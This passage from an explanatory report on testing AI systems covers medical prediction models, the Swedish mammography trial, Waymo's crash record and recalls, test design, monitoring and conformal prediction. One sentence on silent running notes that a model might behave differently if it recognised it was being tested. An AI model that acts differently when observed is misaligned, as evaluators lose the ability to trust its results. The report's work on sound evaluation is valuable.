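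The network trained on both hospitals still did better in Indiana than the networks trained on only one, with an AUC of 0.815 compared with 0.725 and 0.756. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so these figures are rough and the difference could be chance. The single-hospital networks showed no statistically significant drop in Indiana from their internal scores, but with so few cases the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

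Testing in another hospital can't expose a shortcut that works in every hospital. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung and still pass external validation wherever doctors use the same treatment. In an emergency department, it might miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who don't have a tube yet.

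### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

The AUC measures only how well a program ranks patients. Suppose a program predicts twice each patient's true risk of a complication. The ranking is still perfect, but a clinic that refers every patient with a predicted risk above 30% will refer some whose true risk is only 16%. A program is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the complication occurs, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have it.

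A model that sorts pregnant women by risk lost both ranking ability and calibration when researchers tested it in Nigeria. They had built it from public data, mostly from Asia, using measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose, and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. The AUC, which measures ranking ability, fell from 0.964 to 0.865, which is still a good score. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and actual risk, rose from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the study, which appeared in the Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies.

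The average also did not show that the model was nearly useless for the third of women with the highest blood glucose. In this group, the AUC was 0.581, and the model wrongly flagged two-thirds of those who were not at high risk. The group had only about 127 women, and the 95% range for its AUC runs from 0.430 to 0.732, so the model may have been anything from worse than guessing to mediocre for them.

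The choice of training data made a large difference in Nigeria, where models trained on one public collection kept an AUC of 0.920 and those trained on another fell to 0.816. Simpler models such as logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score from the measurements, also transferred better than complex ones. A clinic can often repair calibration by using a modest number of its own records to measure and correct the error in the probabilities. But this simple correction will not fix the ranking if the model ranks women with high glucose almost at random.

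Some models held up better. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a program that predicts delirium, a state of sudden confusion. Its accuracy stayed strong when a separate hospital ran it live on its own patients without retraining it. Unlike the Epic test, this one involved no local adjustment, so it is more direct evidence that a model can carry over to a new hospital. The program still produced many false alarms, which could add to nurses' workload.

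Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed programs that help emergency departments decide whom to treat first. In four studies of adults, the average AUC for predicting critical illness or deterioration was 0.874, and the 95% range for that average was 0.845 to 0.898. The range for a new setting similar to the ones studied was wider, from 0.803 to 0.922. This second range is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know what to expect with its own patients, though it is rough because it rests on only four studies.

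Ashour and El-Banna add that a good AUC doesn't establish that patients do better. They projected that, under certain assumptions, such programs could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but also 45 to 120 more false alarms. Nobody observed those outcomes, so a hospital has to compare patients treated with and without the program to find out whether they happen.

### The Swedish mammography trial

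A program can predict well and still not help, for instance because doctors ignore its alerts or already know what it tells them. Many studies end without testing whether the program helps. *Ophthalmic AI Fails the Clinical Trial Test* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 270 studies of AI in eye care. Researchers reported external validation in 130 of them, but only 49 compared the program directly with clinicians.

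AI for breast cancer screening has much better evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to have her mammogram read with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest estimated risk. Radiologists in this group also had the program's marks to help them.

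Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. AI did not increase false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the number of readings by 44%, as ecancer reported in January 2026. Because the trial assigned women to groups at random, differences in age or health are very unlikely to explain the result. The trial also tested the whole process, including how often radiologists followed or overruled the program's advice.

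Finding more cancers at screening isn't always a benefit, since some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive, and some are tumors that the screening missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The result is reassuring mainly because the AI saved radiologists time without a clear rise in missed cancers. Measuring any effect on breast cancer deaths would take many more years.

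This is about as good as evidence for a medical program gets, but it applies to the setting in Sweden. Randomization makes the two groups of women in the trial similar to each other, but women in other countries may differ from them, and other hospitals may use different mammography machines. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a clinic there would be adding AI to a different process and could not expect the same reduction in work. A Swedish clinic that uses the same program and works the same way has much less reason to doubt that it would get the same result.

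### Simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science that found a far larger difference between AI and doctors. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians with access to reference materials worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and the physicians in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

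In Microsoft's test, the system's lead was 47 percentage points on the very hard cases and 33 on the more ordinary ones. In the Swedish trial, the share of cancers found rose by less than 7 points with AI. A hospital can't use these figures to decide which system would help its patients more, because the Swedish researchers counted cancers in women who had come for screening, while Microsoft counted correct diagnoses in simulated cases.

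The simulation is good evidence of diagnostic ability. Choosing which question to ask next is much closer to a doctor's work than answering a multiple-choice exam, and a lead of 33 points or more is hard to explain away. But the very hard cases came from a journal that publishes them because they are instructive. A doctor in a clinic mostly sees common complaints, and a system that is good at recognizing rare diseases might order too many tests for people with colds. The doctors in the comparison were also generalists, who would normally refer such hard cases to a specialist.

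A simulation also leaves out or simplifies parts of a real consultation. Patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, test results come late, and doctors have to decide whether to trust the system's suggestion. Any of these could shrink the system's lead, but they could also matter less than skeptics expect because the lead is so large. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning real patients to doctors with or without the system, then comparing missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and patient outcomes.

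## The record of driverless cars in use

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, so people can judge them by their performance in real traffic instead of in a simulation. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, publishes crash figures for hundreds of millions of miles. US regulators have also published documents about situations that its cars handled badly. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but some have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through roadworks.

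### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
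|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but so few would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 15% of the human rate.

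These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 crashes with injuries and human drivers would have had 404. Their advantage is much smaller in rear-end crashes (88 against 169), perhaps because a careful driver can't do much about being hit from behind.

The human rates come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Because busy districts have more crashes, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported. It does not raise the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

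Waymo made this comparison itself. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers, and other researchers can recalculate the results from crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo acknowledges several gaps. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and it covers no cities with much snow. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

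The record is also still too short to judge the death rate, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its cars have driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the car stays the same throughout.

On city streets, these gaps are unlikely to explain a difference this large. But the human rates leave out freeways, so the comparison can't show that Waymo is safer than people there.

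The results for separate cities are good evidence that the cars' driving skill carries over to new places. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. In a separate report on its safety data, Waymo says its cars in Atlanta had 86% fewer crashes with injuries over 5.4 million miles than human drivers would have had. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company enters new cities in steps, with trials on closed courses and then on public roads. The results therefore support expansion with testing, but they don't show how the cars would have done without it.

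### School buses

When a carmaker finds a safety defect, it has to report it to NHTSA and offer a remedy, a process called a recall. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so its recalls rarely send a car to a garage. Most of what the public knows about what caused the defects comes from the forms Waymo fills in for these recalls.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school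 bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way, so it moved off. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

The cars were meant to handle this situation, and school buses were not a new kind of input, since Waymo had designed specific behavior for them. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. An update to another part of the system caused the problem, so good results with the earlier version did not guarantee the same with the new one.

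Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October, tested a fix, and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The company said its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

The Austin school district disagreed that the problem was over. It had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of these came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo had assured the district about its software updates. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the fix, but officials pointed to at least three cases after November 17, according to The Washington Times (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo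 refused.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the total number is not public and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

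Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, they may have become less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following twelve. The monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5, even though most of the incidents came after the fix. Summer holidays and changes in the number of cars complicate the comparison further. The later incidents do show that the fix did not end the problem, even though it had passed Waymo's own tests. The public record does not yet show whether they have the same cause as the earlier ones or a new one, and the query is meant to find out.

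### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, but drove in. Nobody was hurt. The Next Web (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, where FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect that day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a more general defect in which cars on faster roads might slow for such water without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, including those with Waymo's two latest generations of driving system.

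The car had detected the water and identified it as a possible danger, so the failure was at least partly in how it responded. The road was also within the scope that Waymo had approved. The report does not describe the training data, so it is unclear whether it included many deep floods on fast roads, or any.

Waymo changed that scope on the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy while Waymo worked on a permanent one.

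Narrowing the scope means a car meets fewer floods, but it doesn't make the car better at handling them. Suppose cars meet a flooded fast road on one trip in a million and mishandle half of them, which makes 500 failures in a billion trips. If the new limits prevent 95% of those encounters, only 25 failures remain, although the cars still mishandle half of the floods they meet. A company can impose such a limit within hours, while a software fix may take months to write and test.

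The remedy works only as well as the company can predict where the danger will be. The company can use forecasts and maps to identify a low road during a storm, but not to predict a burst water main on a sunny day. The limits also stop some trips that would have been safe.

### Freeway construction and closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, according to EVWire, so its freeway record was short when its cars began entering construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such cases. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction lanes.

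The clusters matter when estimating risk from past miles. Human drivers make varied mistakes in roadworks, but the cars all run nearly the same software, so a closure that confuses one will probably confuse the next. A hundred cars that drive through ordinary traffic and the same closure have in effect tested the software on that closure only once, but if they mishandle it, there may be dozens of failures in a night.

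According to Waymo, the cars in the Bay Area cases gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Setting the wrong priorities is poor handling within the intended scope. Failing to recognize the zone might come from too few similar examples in training or from a weakness that more examples would not fix. The report does not include the number of cars that made each mistake, so the public record is not enough to classify the cases fully.

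Waymo stopped freeway driving on May 19 and began installing new software on June 16. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority, and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and made it easier for remote staff to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

Cars then entered closed freeway lanes again, in eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or injury. In a separate incident, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic across a freeway in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

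California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. It called the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were there. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers Waymo's permits for both driverless service and driverless testing. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

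Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said it was evaluating the cars' performance and working with California officials to resume. It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and said the fault arises in unusual circumstances. As with flooding, it dealt with the problem for the time being by keeping the cars out of the situation.

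The DMV based its decision on failures that had recurred after corrective action, in places where a collision could kill someone on foot. This is a sensible reason to pause, and it does not require evidence that Waymo's cars crash more than people do on freeways. But the published counts can't show whether the June update had failed completely, because they leave out how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it, and because the closed-lane recall may involve causes that the update never addressed.

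### Hand signals

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, about intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo had already finished updating the cars on November 6.

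The car had followed the officer at first, so hand signals were not completely new to it. It may have struggled to keep following an instruction once the person who gave it was out of view. Tests in which every officer stays visible would not have revealed this problem, no matter how many hand signals they included. Officers direct traffic on ordinary city streets, so this was a situation the car was meant to handle. It is not publicly known whether the training data included officers who were blocked from view.

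A collision does not always show the software was at fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. To decide whether the software failed, investigators would have to judge whether the car was going too fast for a street full of children at the start of the school day, and whether a careful human driver could have avoided the child.

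### Safer on average, dangerous in places

Waymo's low crash rate is consistent with its recalls because an average over all miles mostly reflects common situations. A driverless car doesn't drink, get tired or look at a phone, which helps it on every ordinary street. A failure in a rare situation can be severe and still barely change the average.

Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes through a kind of closure where the software's rate of injury crashes is 100 times the human average. A million miles would include 100 such miles. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so at 100 times that rate the cars would have about 0.04 in those 100 miles. Adding this to Waymo's current 0.67 gives 0.71 per million miles, which is 81% below the human rate, compared with 82% before.

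The 81% figure is an average, so it doesn't show the risk to a road worker who spends every night beside such a closure. The pregnancy model in Nigeria had the same problem with women who had high blood glucose. Most of the people who benefit from a lower average are passengers and other road users on ordinary streets, while the workers bear most of the added risk.

Waymo's recalls mostly concern incidents without a crash, but its published comparison counts only crashes. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone therefore does not raise the crash rate. Regulators need both kinds of evidence because near misses can reveal a dangerous fault before the crash figures do.

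Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drown in flooded cars every year. A fair comparison would need the human failure rate for each situation, which is much harder to find than a rate for all crashes. Before it decided on the recall, Waymo's safety board did look at how often people illegally pass school buses. Even if the cars turn out to be better than people at this, a fault is worth correcting when Waymo can correct it in every car at once.

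### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars are safer than people, every month of delay causes injuries that the cars would have avoided. Nidhi Kalra, one of the researchers who had calculated the test miles, and David Groves made this argument for the RAND Corporation in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They calculated the deaths under each policy in many possible futures, varying how quickly the cars spread and improved. Over the long run, the earlier start saved more lives in every future they examined, and hundreds of thousands more in some.

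Most of the benefit of releasing driverless cars early comes from the deaths they prevent in the years that would otherwise be spent waiting. A car that is 10% safer than human drivers prevents some deaths now, and it can keep improving while people use it. If developers keep it in the laboratory until it is nearly perfect, they may also learn more slowly without experience on the road.

Waymo makes a similar argument from its own figures. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, and it estimates that this prevents one crash with a serious injury or death every eight days. Stopping the whole service for six months would then lead to about 23 more such crashes, assuming average human drivers covered the same distance instead. The number would be lower if many passengers took a train, or if some of Waymo's miles are empty trips between passengers that a private car would not make.

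People who favor more caution can accept RAND's arithmetic and still object. The calculation assumes a car already known to be at least 10% safer, which someone must first establish. It adds up deaths without distinguishing who dies, although road workers and schoolchildren did not choose to take part. A terrible crash could also turn the public against driverless cars and delay them longer than a cautious start would. Kalra and Groves's result is strongest when early use speeds up improvement without causing a disaster that stops it.

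Most of this dispute is now out of date for city streets. The cars seem close to the level of safety that cautious people wanted to wait for, although the comparison is inexact because RAND's stricter standards were about deaths and Waymo's figures are about crashes. Taking all of the cars off city streets because of the failures on record would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

A narrower limit has much smaller drawbacks. California stopped freeway driving and left the city service running. Austin's school district asked for a pause of a few hours a day, but the district and Waymo disagree about whether the cars pass stopped school buses less often than people do. If they do, as Waymo says, replacing them with human drivers at school times would put more children at risk. If they pass buses more often, the pause would protect children with little downside. The federal query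 may help settle this if investigators compare rates and not just the number of incidents before and after the fix.

The argument about delay is not yet supported for freeways, because the human crash rates in Waymo's comparison exclude them. People have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, so the cars have less room to improve on human drivers there. Until someone compares the cars with human drivers on the same freeways, neither Waymo nor California can calculate whether the halt prevents more injuries than it causes.

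## How to test so that the result supports the claim

People who want to rely on an AI system should first decide what they need to know, then choose test cases that can show it. For example, another hundred million miles on city streets would not settle how well Waymo's cars drive on freeways.

### Writing down the claim

The claim that a program "detects collapsed lungs with 95% accuracy" is too vague to test. A better claim might be that the program flags at least 90% of patients with a collapsed lung and at most 5% of those without one. The claim should also specify the patients and equipment, such as adults who arrive at an emergency department and do not yet have a chest tube, X-rayed on three named types of machine. Testers then know which X-rays to collect. Because none of these patients would have a chest tube, a program that had learned to detect the tube instead of the collapsed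 lung would fail the test.

Testers should choose the patient groups, the measure and the passing score before they see any results. Otherwise they can drop a difficult group of patients, or switch to a more lenient measure, until the program passes. Writing down the scope also lets a children's hospital see that the test did not cover its patients. But the scope includes only the conditions the testers thought of, so if nobody thinks of portable X-ray machines, the test will probably leave them out too.

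### Holding out whole hospitals

Testing on a random split of the data shows how well a system does on more cases from the same sources. To support a claim about new sources, developers need to keep whole sources out of training and test on those.

| Claim about | Keep out of training | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at the same hospitals | Whole patients, with all their scans | Later years, other hospitals |
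| Next year's patients | The most recent period | Changes that have not happened yet |
| A hospital that supplied no data | Whole hospitals | Hospitals unlike any in the collection |
| A group missing from the training data | Everyone in a comparable group | Whether the two groups are alike |

The choice of test images can change the measured accuracy a great deal. Suppose five hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays. Each hospital uses one machine for most of its sickest patients, and every machine leaves its own faint mark on the image. A program that has learned these marks is right about 95% of patients when the marks are familiar. On images with unfamiliar marks, it has to rely on signs of the disease, and its accuracy is about 75%.

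If the developers hold out a random fifth of the 5,000 X-rays for testing, they measure about 95%, because the test X-rays have the same marks as the training X-rays. If they instead train on four hospitals and test on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital has been the test hospital once, they might get 82%, 79%, 76%, 74% and 64%, an average of 75%. The 95% is the right figure for next month's patients at these five hospitals, as long as nobody replaces a machine, but the 75% is the better estimate for a sixth hospital.

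That estimate is also much less certain than it looks. With 5,000 test pictures, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but that margin applies only to new patients from the same five hospitals. For a claim about a new hospital, the sample size is five. If hospital scores follow a bell curve and the new hospital is like a random draw from it, the 95% range for its accuracy runs from about 54% to 96%. Adding hospitals to the test would narrow this range, while adding patients from the same five would barely change it.

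In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained and tested five kinds of program to detect chronic kidney disease, using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, split at random. On the 61 test patients, all five had a perfect AUC of 1.00. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, their AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.58, about as good as guessing.

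The change of hospital may not explain the whole drop. The Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients, and calls the exercise a stress test instead of a formal external validation. Eniolade counted Boston patients as ill if a formula based largely on creatinine, a substance in the blood, indicated poor kidney function. The programs had creatinine as an input, so ranking patients by it alone should have worked well, which makes the poor result odd. It may be partly due to how the study matched the two sets of records. Even so, testing on the random split had not shown that the programs could fail this badly.

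Larger datasets make it easier to use separate hospitals for training, adjustment and testing. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 US hospitals to predict which patients would die in the hospital. The researchers trained the programs on about 60% of the hospitals, made later adjustments using two separate groups of 10% each, and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with ten different assignments of hospitals, which helps to show whether a result depends on which hospitals were in the test.

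### Hidden cases and changed conditions

Someone outside the development team should keep the final test cases and report only an overall score. They should limit the number of attempts, because each one is another chance to score well by luck. Independent testing matters even more for AI agents, whose own checks were a poor guide to their hidden scores in OWE-Bench.

Hiding the test cases from developers stops them from fitting the system to those cases, but it doesn't make the cases suitable. The startup that compared sick older men with healthy students would have got the same misleading score even if its developers had had no access to the test blood samples.

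A hidden test drawn at random will contain few unusual cases. Testers therefore need stress tests, in which they vary the conditions they expect to change, such as the camera, the lighting or the season. They should report the results for each condition separately, since a good average can hide a failure under one of them. They usually can't test every combination. With five conditions and four settings for each, changing one condition at a time takes 16 tests, but covering all the combinations takes 1,024. A program can pass all 16 and still fail when a new camera is used in bad light.

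An experimental US Air Force program for recognizing targets is a well-known case of a system that did well until the conditions changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article on the news site Defense One, reports remarks about the program by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official. The program first did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that on the new data the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it rated its own accuracy at 90%.

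The 90% was the program's own confidence, not a measured score. Defense One does not give the program's accuracy under the original conditions. Military Times, which dates the episode to 2021, later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test.

The story rests on one official's spoken remarks. Simpson did not name the program, and the article gives no data, image count or definition of a right answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the account which change caused the failure. The story is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but a weak basis for estimating how often.

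The episode also shows why stress tests are useful, because the second sensor revealed the weakness while the program was still experimental. Defense One notes that developers of driverless cars can respond to a failure like this by collecting more pictures, but armed forces cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle. Military developers increasingly train their systems on artificial images instead. If they also test on artificial images, they need evidence that those images resemble what a real sensor would record.

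### Silent running and staged release

The next step is silent running, in which the system records an answer for each live case but staff don't act on it. Testers later compare the recorded answers with what happened. The old Epic sepsis program ran this way while hospitals tested its replacement.

Silent running exposes problems that don't appear in tidy research data, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours too late for the program to use, or a field that a nurse left blank. The cases are also real, so a model that might behave differently if it recognized a test has fewer clues that it is being tested.

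But silent running can't show how people would respond to the system, or whether anyone would be better off. Existing treatment can also make the program look worse than it is. If the program predicts sepsis, and a doctor who never saw the prediction prevents the sepsis with antibiotics, testers will count the prediction as a false alarm. The method suits agents less well than programs that only make predictions. If an agent proposes to change a file and the change isn't allowed, testers can't see what the agent would have done next.

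To learn how people respond, an organization has to let some of them use the system. It can start with one ward or 1% of customers, check the results, and then expand. This limits the harm from a failure, but small stages miss rare failures. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 uses, a first stage of 1,000 uses has about a 10% chance of showing at least one such failure, while a stage of 30,000 uses has about a 95% chance. The size of each stage should depend on the failure rate the organization wants to rule out.

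Choosing at random which wards start first helps, because wards that volunteer are often the best staffed and most enthusiastic, and their results may be better than others can expect. Random choice also lets researchers compare the wards that have the system with those still waiting for it. The organization should decide in advance what result would make it stop, because by the later stages many people will have a reason to continue. Even a careful release leaves some conditions untested. For example, one that runs from May to September does not test the system in flu season.

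### Monitoring and retesting

After release, an organization can monitor the inputs, the results, or both. It can check inputs immediately, without knowing the right answers, for changes such as a sudden rise in patients' ages or a blood test missing from half the records. Results are more informative but take longer to arrive. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

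Detecting a change in the inputs does not show how much accuracy has changed. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied standard measures of shift to eight prediction tasks. The measures detected a shift in all eight, but the size of the shift had almost no relation to how much worse the predictions became (correlations of 0.19 or less). A better warning sign was how heavily a program relied on its single most important input, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the severity of the failure across 16 tasks. That makes sense, because a program that depends on one input has little other information to use when that input changes. But 16 tasks is a small number, and the result comes from the paper that proposed the measure.

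When the inputs change, an organization should collect the correct answers for a random sample of recent cases, including cases the system did not flag. A bank that rejects everyone its program rates as risky will never find out how many of them would have repaid, and a hospital that does follow-up scans only on flagged patients will not find the illnesses the program missed.

Monitoring can detect a problem only after it has begun to affect people, so organizations should also retest before any change they make, such as a retrained model, a new camera, a different alert level or a new group of users. Waymo's trouble with school buses followed an update to another part of the software, so retesting only the part that changed is not enough.

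Testers should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. If the old version got 920 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 930, the update may have fixed 10 cases and broken none, or fixed 60 and broken 50. If all 50 come from one clinic, that clinic is worse off. Old cases are useful for showing that a familiar fault has returned, but testers need fresh cases to find new faults. After many updates, the old set will also have become a validation set.

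### Prediction sets with a guarantee

These steps give evidence about a system's average performance, but users may also want to know how far to trust a particular answer. A program's own confidence is not enough, as the Air Force case suggests. Conformal prediction can turn that confidence into a guarantee. The program gives a set of answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, called the coverage.

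For a program that predicts whether a patient is ill, the method works as follows:

1. The developers take 99 patients who played no part in training and whose right answers they know. These are the calibration cases.
2. They give each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability the program assigned to the right answer. A high score means the program was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. In this example, it is 0.7.
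4. For a new patient, they include every answer whose score would be 0.7 or less, which means every answer that the program considers at least 30% likely.

If the program gives a new patient an 80% chance of being ill, the set contains only "ill". At 55%, the set contains both "ill" and "not ill", and a doctor knows to look more closely.

If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 others, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds however good or bad the program is. A useless program can reach 90% coverage by giving both answers for nearly everyone, so users also need to know how large the sets are.

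The guarantee applies only if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. *KMM-CP* (2026) tested the method on programs that predict properties of molecules, with coverage targets from 50% to 90%. On a collection of possible HIV drugs, actual coverage missed the target by an average of 0.4 percentage points when the test molecules were a random sample, and by 18.3 points when they differed in chemical structure from the earlier ones. For molecules that may pass from the blood into the brain, the miss grew from 3.5 to 45.8 points. Each comparison used the same collection, so the larger misses came from how it was split.

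Moving between hospitals did far less damage in the study by You and colleagues. They divided patients by whether the hospital had recorded a certain measurement. Coverage in the group further from the 90% target missed it by an average of 2.9 to 4.0 points across the three kinds of program they tried. Calibrating the two groups separately reduced the average miss to between 1.7 and 2.6 points.

This improvement shrank for all three programs when the researchers looked at each hospital separately, and for one program the separate calibration made coverage worse. Combining hospitals can hide errors because they cancel out. If coverage is 96% in one hospital and 84% in another of the same size, the combined figure is 90%, although neither hospital has the coverage the developers promised. A hospital that wants 90% coverage for its own patients has to measure coverage on those patients.

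Eniolade found the worst case in Boston, where the sets contained the right answer for only 21% to 25% of patients, against a target of 90%. One program's sets contained the right answer for 23 of the 97 patients. Because 23 patients had the disease, a program that called everyone ill would have got the same result. This program gave a single answer for every patient, so a doctor would have seen no sign of doubt. Another program gave an empty set for about half the patients, which would at least have warned a doctor that something was wrong.

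Developers can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new inputs. This restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the developers know how much more or less common each kind of input has become. It cannot help when the calibration cases never included a kind of input or when the right answers have changed.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

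Another safeguard is out-of-distribution detection, in which the system detects inputs unlike its training data and passes them to a person. The system scores each new input by how unusual it is, for example by its distance from the most similar training examples, and flags any input that scores above a cutoff.

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to detect harmful requests to language models. Unlike most safety classifiers, its detector learned from about 40,000 harmless requests and no harmful ones. Three language models convert each request into numbers that represent its meaning, and the detector measures how close those numbers are to those of the harmless requests.

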